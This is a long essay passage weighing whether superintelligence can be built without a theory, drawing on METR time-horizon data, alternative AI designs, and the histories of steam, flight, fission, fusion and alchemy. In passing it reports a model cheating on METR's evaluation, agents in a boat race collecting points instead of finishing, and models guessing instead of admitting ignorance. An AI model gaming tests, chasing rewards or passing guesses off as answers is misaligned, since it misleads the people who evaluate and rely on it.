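where $t$ is the human time for the task, $k$ describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$ the formula gives one half, so an agent with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

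In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, the horizon rises from three and a half minutes for the first GPT-4 to five hours and twenty minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The rate of growth depends on where one starts counting:

| Models released since | Time to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
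| 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

On the older set of tasks, the length of task that AI models can finish has doubled every 109 days since 2024, or roughly every three to four months. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

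### How far to trust the chart

The individual horizon estimates are uncertain. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged set, and estimated the rest. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. According to the technology site eWEEK (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

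The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never shifted by more than 10%. While growth is this fast, an error in the horizons has little effect on forecast dates, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current rate.

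A statistician's analysis gives another reason to doubt the recent acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty climbs steadily beyond half an hour. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models of early 2024 had horizons of a few minutes, so some of the rapid growth since then probably came from progress through this easier range. That can't explain the climb from a few hours to a week.

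The tasks themselves are a bigger problem for predicting superintelligence from the chart. They are mostly self-contained software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people rather than a program judge the whole result. It also compares its human completion times to those of a new hire, because someone who already knows a project would often be faster.

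For the November update, METR therefore added some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is quick progress on an ability that sceptics consider out of reach, though METR has too few tasks of this kind to plot a trend.

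Data from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the tasks that its own researchers give to agents. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). The 46% success rate suggests a horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's real work, compared with a week on METR's tasks.

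The writer Ramez Naam emphasized this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compared the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. According to Faisal, Naam's figures were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Those estimates are conversions from other benchmark scores rather than results of METR's own tests of the models, and Naam acknowledges that critics have objected to the conversion. Critics have also pointed out that some tasks are impossible, which would lower any success rate on real work.

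Even if Naam is exactly right, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if agents improved as fast on real work as on METR's tasks, their horizon on real work would lag by only a year and a half. Naam's most important finding is that they improve more slowly on real work. From June to October, OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and he has detailed figures for only one company. But if the pattern lasts, forecasts that extend METR's trend will be much too early for all work that a computer can't grade.

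METR's measure also can't detect superintelligence directly, because its unit is the time a human expert needs. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would go from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months. A system that could do any task an expert could finish in a year would transform the economy, but it might still be no more capable than the expert.

### The abilities that sceptics say are missing

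Critics of language models tend to name the same missing abilities: learning continually, learning from little data, working reliably and coping with unfamiliar situations. If current methods can't provide these abilities, they may keep producing models that are better at programming and mathematics without ever producing a superintelligence.

Continual learning has changed the least. Developers stop adjusting a model's weights when training ends, so a month of work on a project leaves the model unchanged, and it keeps only what it has written down. These notes help, but a new employee gets better at the job without having to look up earlier lessons. Nobody has shown that larger models will close this gap. Nor has anyone shown that superintelligence requires models to learn on the job as people do, since a company can train a new model on what earlier ones did.

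People also still learn from far less data than AI systems do. A reporter for Transformer got a driving licence in Florida after the required 50 hours behind the wheel. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and its cars still sometimes drive in circles for no apparent reason. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the reporter's 50 hours come to 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over a hundred thousand times as much practice on real roads alone.

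It isn't clear how much AI's inefficiency at learning matters. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning things that are relevant in the human world. People did not evolve to predict how proteins fold, for example. And an AI that needs far more practice than a person can still become superhuman where practice is plentiful. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without examples of human games, and beat the leading chess program. The inefficiency matters most where practice is slow, expensive or dangerous, as in medicine, management and much of science.

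Large language models differ in reliability more than one would expect if unreliability were a basic flaw in the method. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a benchmark of factual questions, AA-Omniscience, to measure how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If one model guesses on 4% of the questions it can't answer correctly and another on 59%, guessing depends largely on how developers train a model, and they can reduce it.

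A model that admits ignorance still hasn't finished the job, however, and small error rates add up over long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will get through twenty steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. It can do better if it notices and fixes its mistakes, as good agents increasingly do. But METR found that many failures recur on every attempt. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps with the mixed third, but the model is missing some skill or knowledge for the tasks it always fails.

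Generalisation, which Sutskever considers the main weakness, is the hardest to judge, partly because outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training. Transformer describes two experiments with contrasting results. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They found that the model had formed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. A later team trained models on driving directions in New York until they predicted the turns almost perfectly, but the city map inside those models was full of nonsensical routes. So a network that predicts well may have learned the structure behind its data, or something messier that happens to give the right answers.

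Large models show the same unevenness. METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons in several fields outside software, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons to differ by a factor of a hundred or more across all paid work. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can only repeat what they have read. They still can't design a test that METR wants to use. Sceptics can fairly claim, at most, that success at work a computer can mark transfers poorly to work it can't. Some still say there has been no progress, which is wrong.

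### World models and learning from experience

Several researchers have left large companies because they think closing these gaps requires a different kind of system. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has the most detailed alternative. While a language model predicts the next word, LeCun's design compresses sights, sounds and words into an abstract summary that drops unimportant details, and predicts how the summary will change. Researchers call the predictive part a world model. A second part takes actions and learns from the consequences. It can also use the world model to simulate actions before choosing one.

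LeCun's design is closer to a blueprint than anything behind today's language models, because he can name its parts and say what each one is for, but it has a much shorter track record. A robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command, but planning with such models works only for fairly short, specific tasks. The design doesn't yet include a way to get from tasks like moving a cup to projects like launching a product. The video it needs is also harder to find than text, and start-ups are paying people to film themselves doing laundry with head-mounted cameras.

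Other world models generate pictures instead of summaries. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an AI agent can walk around in, but only for a few minutes. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that current models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". People who dismissed GPT-2, which was released in 2019, were wrong about what followed, but many technologies at that stage never developed much further.

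Richard Sutton's alternative puts learning from experience first. Enthusiasts for scaling admire his "Bitter Lesson" that general methods with lots of computing power usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge, but he doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. His former student David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning and AlphaZero, has raised over $1 billion for the company Ineffable Intelligence. Silver wants to build a system that learns everything by trial and error, without any human text.

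AlphaZero shows that Silver's approach can work in games, which have exact rules, easily repeated practice and an undisputed winner. Silver has no product yet, and his approach has excelled only in a narrow range of tasks. Extending it to ordinary life requires a substitute for those three things. The difficulty was evident in an early OpenAI experiment, where researchers rewarded agents for collecting points in a boat race, and the agents drove in circles collecting points and never finished.

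A third group wants to combine language models with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, no matter how tightly it is woven. His company, Unreasonable Labs, advertised a strong, light and flexible sheet that its system had modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, and it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had published on such structures for decades, so the example doesn't show that the new system can do anything a language model can't.

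LeCun's AMI Labs has also raised over $1 billion, as has World Labs, the world-model company of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. This funding is little evidence that their ideas are right, and the companies disagree about what is missing, but their work shows that the field is pursuing more than one approach. OpenAI itself has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to look for new architectures.

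### Copying a brain, and computing a perfect agent

Whole brain emulation would not require its builders to understand intelligence. They would scan a brain in enough detail to record every neuron and connection, write software that imitates each part, and run it. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom laid out the steps in a 2008 roadmap. The brain's existence supports this route more than any other, provided the copy is good enough.

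Brain emulation requires a copy detailed enough to reproduce the original's behaviour, and nobody can yet carry out the main steps for a human brain. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but for decades afterwards nobody could reproduce the worm's behaviour from it, partly because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. In 2024 researchers completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, around 600,000 times as many. Even a perfect copy would only be as clever as the original person, so its builders would still have to speed it up, multiply it or improve it to get a superintelligence.

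AIXI, the ideal agent from the first section, has the opposite problem. Its definition is complete and fits on a page, but nobody can run it. The definition requires finding the shortest program that describes an environment. This means knowing which shorter programs eventually produce the right output and which run for ever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this.

Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, also described a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to $l$ bits long and gives each one a time limit $t$, so each decision takes about $t \cdot 2^{l}$ steps. For programs of 1,000 bits, equivalent to about 125 characters of text, $2^{l}$ is around $10^{301}$. The method would work, but a computer could not finish a single decision before the stars burn out. In 2011 researchers ran a much cruder approximation, which learned to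 play a simplified version of Pac-Man. AIXI remains a mathematical ideal that is of almost no help to people building AI systems.

### Which kind of theory is missing

The sceptics are right that nobody has a theory of how to reach superintelligence, if a theory means an explanation. Nobody can explain why training on text and graded problems produces the abilities it does, or predict which abilities will come next or where the process will stop. If a design would count as a theory, the sceptics are still nearly right, since the most anyone has is an outline like LeCun's.

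If a route to superintelligence needs only a procedure, whether a viable one exists depends on what "viable" means. Nobody has a procedure that is known to produce superintelligence. But developers have one that has made AI systems better at checkable work every year since 2019 and has begun to improve them on tasks requiring judgment. OpenAI's researchers already use it to speed up their own research. Whether it can produce superintelligence is an open question even among the people running it. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has put the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at roughly 50%, and superintelligence may need more. Still, a sceptic who calls the procedure hopeless has to explain why Hassabis is wrong to leave a roughly 50% chance that AGI needs no more big ideas, and the fact that nobody understands the procedure isn't enough to show that.

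## Technologies built before and after anyone understood them

A sceptic who argues that superintelligence is far off because nobody can explain why the procedure works is relying on the general rule from the first section, that anything without a theory is far off. Engineers have tried to build many machines without a theory, so we can test the rule against history. Steam engines, aeroplanes, nuclear reactors and fusion power stations are reasonable cases to start with, because historians know roughly when people understood each one and when, if ever, they got it working.

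### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen's first successful engine started pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the air outside pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The engine wasted most of its fuel because every stroke heated the cylinder and then cooled it. James Watt reduced this waste in the 1760s by condensing the steam in a separate chamber.

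The theory came much later. Sadi Carnot published his book on the motive power of heat in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine. As *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) recounts, he argued that a heat engine needs a difference in temperature, and that the work an ideal engine gets out of a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures. In modern notation, the largest fraction of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

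$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 20 °C (293 K), the limit is about 21%. Newcomen's engines managed around 1%, so there was a lot of room for improvement, but nobody could have calculated how much. Even in 1824, people were still arguing about whether steam engines could go on improving without limit, and Carnot complained that they were improving them almost by chance.

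Lord Kelvin and Rudolf Clausius had turned Carnot's ideas into modern thermodynamics by the 1860s. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) calls thermodynamics arguably the first branch of physics that scientists developed to improve an existing technology.

Newcomen did have some science to draw on. Seventeenth-century experimenters had shown that the atmosphere presses on everything with great force, and his engine depended on that pressure. Historians disagree about how much of this work he knew. *AI and World Models* (2026) claims more broadly that engineering has progressed in step with natural science for two hundred years. This fairly describes electronics, but the science of heat came a century after Newcomen's engine.

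### Aeroplanes

On 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, Simon Newcomb, then one of America's most famous astronomers, published a pessimistic article about flying machines. He has been a stock example of the foolish expert ever since, which is a little unfair because his arguments weren't stupid.

*The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary from the time, gives the argument he thought most fundamental. If an inventor enlarges a machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. Doubling every dimension makes the machine eight times as heavy with only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much weight. This is correct and a real difficulty. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so the bigger machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times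 as fast ($\sqrt{2}$), and a designer doesn't have to keep the same design.

Newcomb also asked how a pilot could ever stop. An aeroplane stays up only because it is moving, so when it slows down it falls. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints, he doubted that even the most imaginative inventor had "put upon paper" a successful way round this. Cal Newport's complaint about superintelligence has much the same form. Pilots solve Newcomb's problem by slowing down just above the ground. The Wrights already knew how to do this, having landed their gliders hundreds of times, but Newcomb didn't know them.

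Today in Science History quotes him as thinking that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces would let people fly, but that the twentieth century would quite likely reveal new forces that could. He never said that human flight was centuries away. He was wrong that a breakthrough was missing, although people closer to the problem were hardly more optimistic. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years.

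The Wrights had no theory of lift. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski worked out the basic mathematics between 1902 and 1906, and Ludwig Prandtl published a usable theory of whole wings in 1918. The brothers relied on measurements instead. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, they built a small wind tunnel, tested up to two hundred miniature wings in it and made their own tables. They used these to choose which wing to build, though the tables couldn't explain why a curved wing produces lift.

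### Nuclear reactors

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine", but a nuclear reactor was running nine years later.

Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) explains that Rutherford was talking about firing protons at nuclei with an accelerator. Nearly all of them miss, so the machine uses far more energy than the few hits release, and he was right that nobody would get useful power that way. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford also suspected there might be a better way and played it down because he feared a terrible weapon. If so, experts can be more pessimistic in public than in private. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the meeting, contains the "moonshine" warning, but it also calls it certain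 that the neutron will be a very powerful tool for research. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them.

That same month the physicist Leo Szilard was crossing a London street when he thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits a nucleus releases more neutrons to split others. He didn't know of any element that would do this. At the end of 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium splits when neutrons hit it. AIP's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* says nobody had anticipated this. Even then Enrico Fermi, who went on to build the reactor, thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that he put the odds at 10%. In March 1939 three teams found that uranium releases about two neutrons for each one it absorbs, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's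 technical information office. In the summer of 1940 the researchers' first question was still whether a chain reaction was possible under any circumstances, according to the US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

The builders needed quite a lot of theory. The central quantity is $k$, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If $k$ is below 1, every chain dies out. Uranium gives off a few stray neutrons by itself, and each of them leads to a total of

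$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons, which is 10 when $k = 0.9$ and 100 when $k = 0.99$. The count therefore shoots up as $k$ approaches 1, and builders who measure it can tell that they are getting close before they arrive.

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how Fermi's team used this in Chicago in 1942. Their measurements had already shown that a very large block of their best uranium and graphite would have a $k$ of 1.067, and a block of the more plentiful kind 1.039. A small pile loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain a chain reaction, so the pile had to reach a certain size. As they stacked the layers, they tracked a number that would fall to zero at that size. It was 390 at layer 15, 70 at layer 45, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through the last two readings reaches zero just before layer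 56, and they stopped at layer 57. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Fermi was so sure of what would happen next that he sent everybody to lunch first on 2 December.

The theory wasn't perfect. The pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had required, and the team had to measure the crucial numbers because nobody could calculate them from the forces inside the nucleus. But trial and error alone would almost certainly have failed. Fermi thought the hardest part was probably getting enough exceptionally pure graphite and uranium, and nobody would have bothered to do that without knowing that impurities absorb neutrons. With everything in place, $k$ was about 1.0006.

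The wait for the theory ($A$ in the first section) was a little over five years from Rutherford's speech, and building the reactor ($B$) took about four more. The sceptic's rule fails here even though the theory had to come first.

### Fusion power

A few months after the moonshine speech, Rutherford and two colleagues fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in the laboratory. By 1939 Hans Bethe had explained how fusion powers the stars. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the physicist who chaired the first United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades.

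Physicists even know what a fusion reactor has to achieve. In the form they now use, the condition for the easiest fuel is roughly

$$n\,T\,\tau \geq 3 \times 10^{21}\ \text{keV}\cdot\text{s}/\text{m}^3$$

where $n$ is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, $T$ is their temperature in energy units, and $\tau$ is how long the hot gas keeps its heat. At 15 keV (about 170 million degrees) and $10^{20}$ nuclei per cubic metre, the gas has to stay hot for two seconds. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but its lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. There is still no commercial fusion power plant.

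A sceptic might say that fusion researchers lacked the theory that mattered. They understood the reaction but not how the hot gas would move and escape, and they still choose the size of new machines partly by fitting curves to the performance of old ones, much as AI developers use scaling laws. This is a good objection, but it also shows how easily people can call a theory complete or missing once they know how long the technology took.

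### Where the failures are

Here are the four cases. A wait counts as short if it lasted less than about twenty years after serious work began. The bottom-right box needs a fifth case.

| | Short wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Builders had the main theory first** | Nuclear reactor (fission discovered 1938, reactor 1942) | Fusion power (reactions understood by 1939, no power plant yet) |
| **Builders lacked it** | Newcomen's engine (about ten years' work, 1712); the Wrights' aeroplane (1899 to 1903) | Turning base metals into gold (well over a thousand years of attempts) |

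The four famous cases have the bias towards successes described in the first section, so on their own they would suggest that the lack of a theory never delayed anyone for long. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* lists other things that people invented without written science, including fermentation, wheels, gunpowder, clocks and velcro. The list has the same bias, and most of the things on it are old or fairly simple.

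Alchemy is the best counterexample. Alchemists heated, dissolved and distilled metals for centuries, but chemical reactions only rearrange an atom's outer electrons, and turning one element into another requires changing the nucleus. Physicists had clear evidence for the nucleus in 1911, and by 1919 Rutherford had turned nitrogen into oxygen. Similarly, doctors had no reliable cure for plague until the 1940s, half a century after bacteriologists found the microbe responsible.

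How long a technology took to develop also depends on when one starts counting. Heron of Alexandria built toy steam engines in the first century, so one could say that a useful steam engine took over 1,600 years. Leonardo da Vinci sketched flying machines four centuries before the Wright brothers flew. A sceptic can get a long wait by counting from early ideas like these, while an optimist can get a shorter one by counting from when the people who succeeded began work.

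So the rule that every technology without a theory is far off is false. Such technologies may well tend to be far off, but nobody can estimate how strong that tendency is from five hand-picked cases.

Unlike the alchemists, Newcomen could tell when he was getting closer. An engine that pumps a little water is a poor engine that somebody can improve, but an alchemist who fails to make gold gets no hint about what to change. A theory matters most when people can't see partial success. Suppose a machine has ten parts and there are ten ways to make each part, of which only one works. A builder who can test the parts separately needs at most $10 \times 10 = 100$ trials. One who learns nothing until the whole machine works may need $10^{10}$, or ten billion. Real machines don't divide up so neatly, but the gap is so large that feedback on partial success would still save many trials.

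### Alchemy at a machine-learning conference

Machine-learning researchers also argued about this in December 2017. At NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award for a ten-year-old paper. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy, because researchers relied on tricks that worked but that they didn't understand. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing that "Alchemy worked", so he wasn't calling machine learning useless.

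In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun called Rahimi's comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have "almost always preceded" the theory that explains them, and cited the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and won't study a complicated one until it matters in practice. He compared Rahimi's attitude to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. He also thought the attitude was dangerous because it had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years. The networks worked, but nobody could prove that they would, so researchers moved to methods with better theorems.

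LeCun's best argument is his history of neural networks, because it shows that demanding a theory has held people back in this same field. His list of inventions is weaker, partly because it contains only successes. Radio did precede information theory, as he says, but it came about thirty years after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer on paper in 1936, before anybody had built an electronic one.

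The two sides were also closer than they sounded. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht wrote that they wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention", and that by rigour they mostly meant simple, controlled experiments rather than theorems. One of their examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique for making networks easier to train, which they said worked amazingly well even though they didn't understand it. Nobody in the dispute was making a forecast. Rahimi was complaining that the field was moving fast without understanding its own methods, so his complaint is poor evidence that it will move slowly.

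### What theorists can explain now

Eight years later, people who expect a theory still use Rahimi's word. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say that training large models "remains more alchemy than science" and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They think the mysteries may be deeper than they were ten or twenty years ago, but they also describe several things theorists have worked out.

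One of the nicest concerns the size of the steps in training. Picture the penalty as a valley and the network as a ball somewhere on its side. If the valley has curvature $\lambda$, the penalty at distance $x$ from the bottom is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, and a training step of size $\eta$ moves the ball from $x$ to

$$x - \eta\lambda x = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x.$$

When the curvature $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the ball overshoots and lands further from the bottom than it started, so training would be expected to diverge. In experiments where each step uses all the training data, the curvature climbs to about $2/\eta$ and hovers there. Theorists can now explain that it stops climbing because the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, but they still can't explain why it climbs at all in realistic networks.

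Some of the theory is already useful. A developer can't afford to train a large model many times to find the best settings. Theorists worked out how the settings should change as a network gets wider, so developers can tune a small model and carry the results over to a large one.

Scaling laws are a harder test. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can reliably predict in advance, across realistic settings, how steeply a model's error will fall. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have made a start for models limited by the amount of training text. The reasoning goes roughly like this. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and the relation fades with distance $n$ as $n^{-\beta}$. With $D$ words of training text, random noise hides any relation weaker than about $D^{-1/2}$, so the model can learn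 to use context only up to a distance of about $D^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the avoidable error falls with the length of usable context as $n^{-\gamma}$, then it falls with the amount of text as

$$D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can come from the text itself, without training a model. The predictions closely matched experiments, although the experiments used fairly small models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

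*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) approaches the same problem from linguistics. It derives scaling laws from the old observation that a few words are very common and most are rare, using the rate at which new words appear in a longer text as an intermediate step. It does not explain why the information in language grows so regularly.

Simon and colleagues expect theorists to solve ten major open problems within the next decade, including how to predict scaling laws. If building superintelligence required those solutions, their forecast would imply a delay of years, not centuries. But most of the problems are about how networks learn. Theorists could solve all ten and still not know whether a network trained on today's tasks would ever become superintelligent.

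Others doubt that theory will ever catch up. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that with systems this complex, practice has to come first and may stay ahead for good, just as people farmed for ten thousand years before molecular biology existed. Fermi's reactor shows that practice doesn't have to come first in all engineering. If the claim is true of language models, though, it would undermine the sceptic's premise, because developers would be making progress with no theory coming. It would also weaken the optimists' case, because if people can learn what works only by building it, nobody can say in advance that superintelligence will work.

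### Which pattern deep learning fits

So far deep learning looks most like flight before 1903. Developers have no full theory, but they have good measurements and can see partial success. If a model solves 30% of a set of problems, they can work on raising that score.

That comparison fits the progress developers have already made better than it fits superintelligence. Alchemists found plenty of useful things while failing to make gold, and some made yellow alloys that looked like progress towards it. A sceptic can say that AI companies are in the same position, with coding agents as the useful by-products and rising benchmark scores as the yellow alloys. The weak results on judgment and research taste in the last section give this view some support. Similarly, engineers improved the steam engine for almost two centuries, but it remained too heavy to be a practical way to power an aeroplane,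 and the Wrights used a petrol engine instead.

I think the comparison with gold goes too far, because the alchemists never produced any gold, while AI systems have already overtaken skilled people at some kinds of intellectual work. The comparison with steam is harder to dismiss. If today's methods stop short of superintelligence, the wait will depend on how soon someone finds the equivalent of the petrol engine.

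Without a theory, developers get no advance warning. Fermi's team knew which layer to stop at, but AI developers can't say which model, if any, would be a superintelligence. *AI and World Models* argues that engineers can't make a valid safety case for a device without a tested theory of it. That is a strong reason not to trust a superintelligence built by trial and error, but it doesn't stop anyone from building one.

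All of this assumes that people can build a mind before they understand how it works, as they did with engines and wings. The physicist David Deutsch disagrees, arguing that nobody can program a computer to think without first explaining what thinking is.

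## Deutsch's argument that thinking cannot be programmed before it is explained

David Deutsch is an Oxford physicist who published the first full account of a universal quantum computer in 1985. In *Creative blocks*, a 2012 Aeon essay, he argued that AGI must be possible but that researchers had made no progress towards it in sixty years. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a talk in which Deutsch similarly said that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that there is no sign it is close.

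The success of language models hasn't changed Deutsch's mind. In The Spectator's *David Deutsch* (2025), he said that AI developers were "nowhere near" AGI and that existing language models were not the way to reach it. But in Sana's podcast episode *The beginning of infinity*, he guessed that they help him write about twice as fast, and said they were heading in a great direction, though one "almost the opposite" of AGI's.

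His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The laws of physics allow a computer to do anything a brain can do, so some possible program would make a computer think.
2. Thinking means creating new explanations.
3. No known programming method does that.
4. Nobody can write a program that does it without first explaining how a mind creates explanations.
5. So AGI has to wait for an advance in philosophy.

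### A program that must exist

Deutsch bases the first step of his argument on his own work in physics. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In the 1980s he proved that if quantum theory is true, a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. A brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate one.

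Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a largely sympathetic review of the essay, notes that the existence of brains already suggests the same conclusion, as Byrnes argued. Deutsch's proof adds that the material makes no difference. A critic who says that only living cells can think has to find something in cells that a computer can't simulate.

The proof doesn't help anybody find the program, though. Similarly, every novel that people will write in the next century already exists as a possible sequence of letters, but that doesn't help novelists write them.

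Deutsch doesn't think faster computers would help much either. In Naval's interview *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he guessed that he could write an AGI program on the computer he already owns if he knew how. Unlike most AI sceptics, he believes the only thing missing is an idea.

### Guessing and criticising

Deutsch takes his account of thinking from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, a 2019 book chapter, Deutsch illustrates this account with a prehistoric person watching somebody cut a groove in wood and put dry kindling in it. The watcher can copy this only by working out what each action is for. The purpose isn't visible, so the watcher has to guess it, and most first guesses will be wrong.

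He contrasts this with induction, the idea that people get their theories by assuming the future will be like the past. For decades, every calendar he saw showed a year beginning with 19. He wasn't surprised when a year began with 20, because he had an explanation of how calendars work. Someone who had only extended the pattern would have expected another 19.

His criticism of Bayesian methods follows from this. Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, defines Bayesianism as the doctrine that it is always rational to represent beliefs as probabilities. A Bayesian who sees some evidence $e$ changes the probability of each hypothesis $h$ by the rule

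$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{i} P(e \mid h_i)\,P(h_i)}$$

where the sum covers every hypothesis under consideration. Suppose the watcher thinks there is a 70% chance that the groove is decoration and a 30% chance that it is for making fire. The woodcutter then fills it with kindling, which is 90% likely if it is for fire and 10% likely if it is decoration. The probability of fire rises to $0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07)$, or about 79%. But if the watcher had never thought of fire, its probability would have started at zero, and the rule would have kept it at zero whatever the woodcutter did next. Updating chooses among ideas that somebody already has.

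Deutsch is right that Bayes' rule provides no method for coming up with hypotheses. The usual reply is that a reasoner could start with every possible hypothesis, as AIXI does, but no computer can run AIXI. A practical machine has to come up with a few good guesses out of an astronomical number of bad ones.

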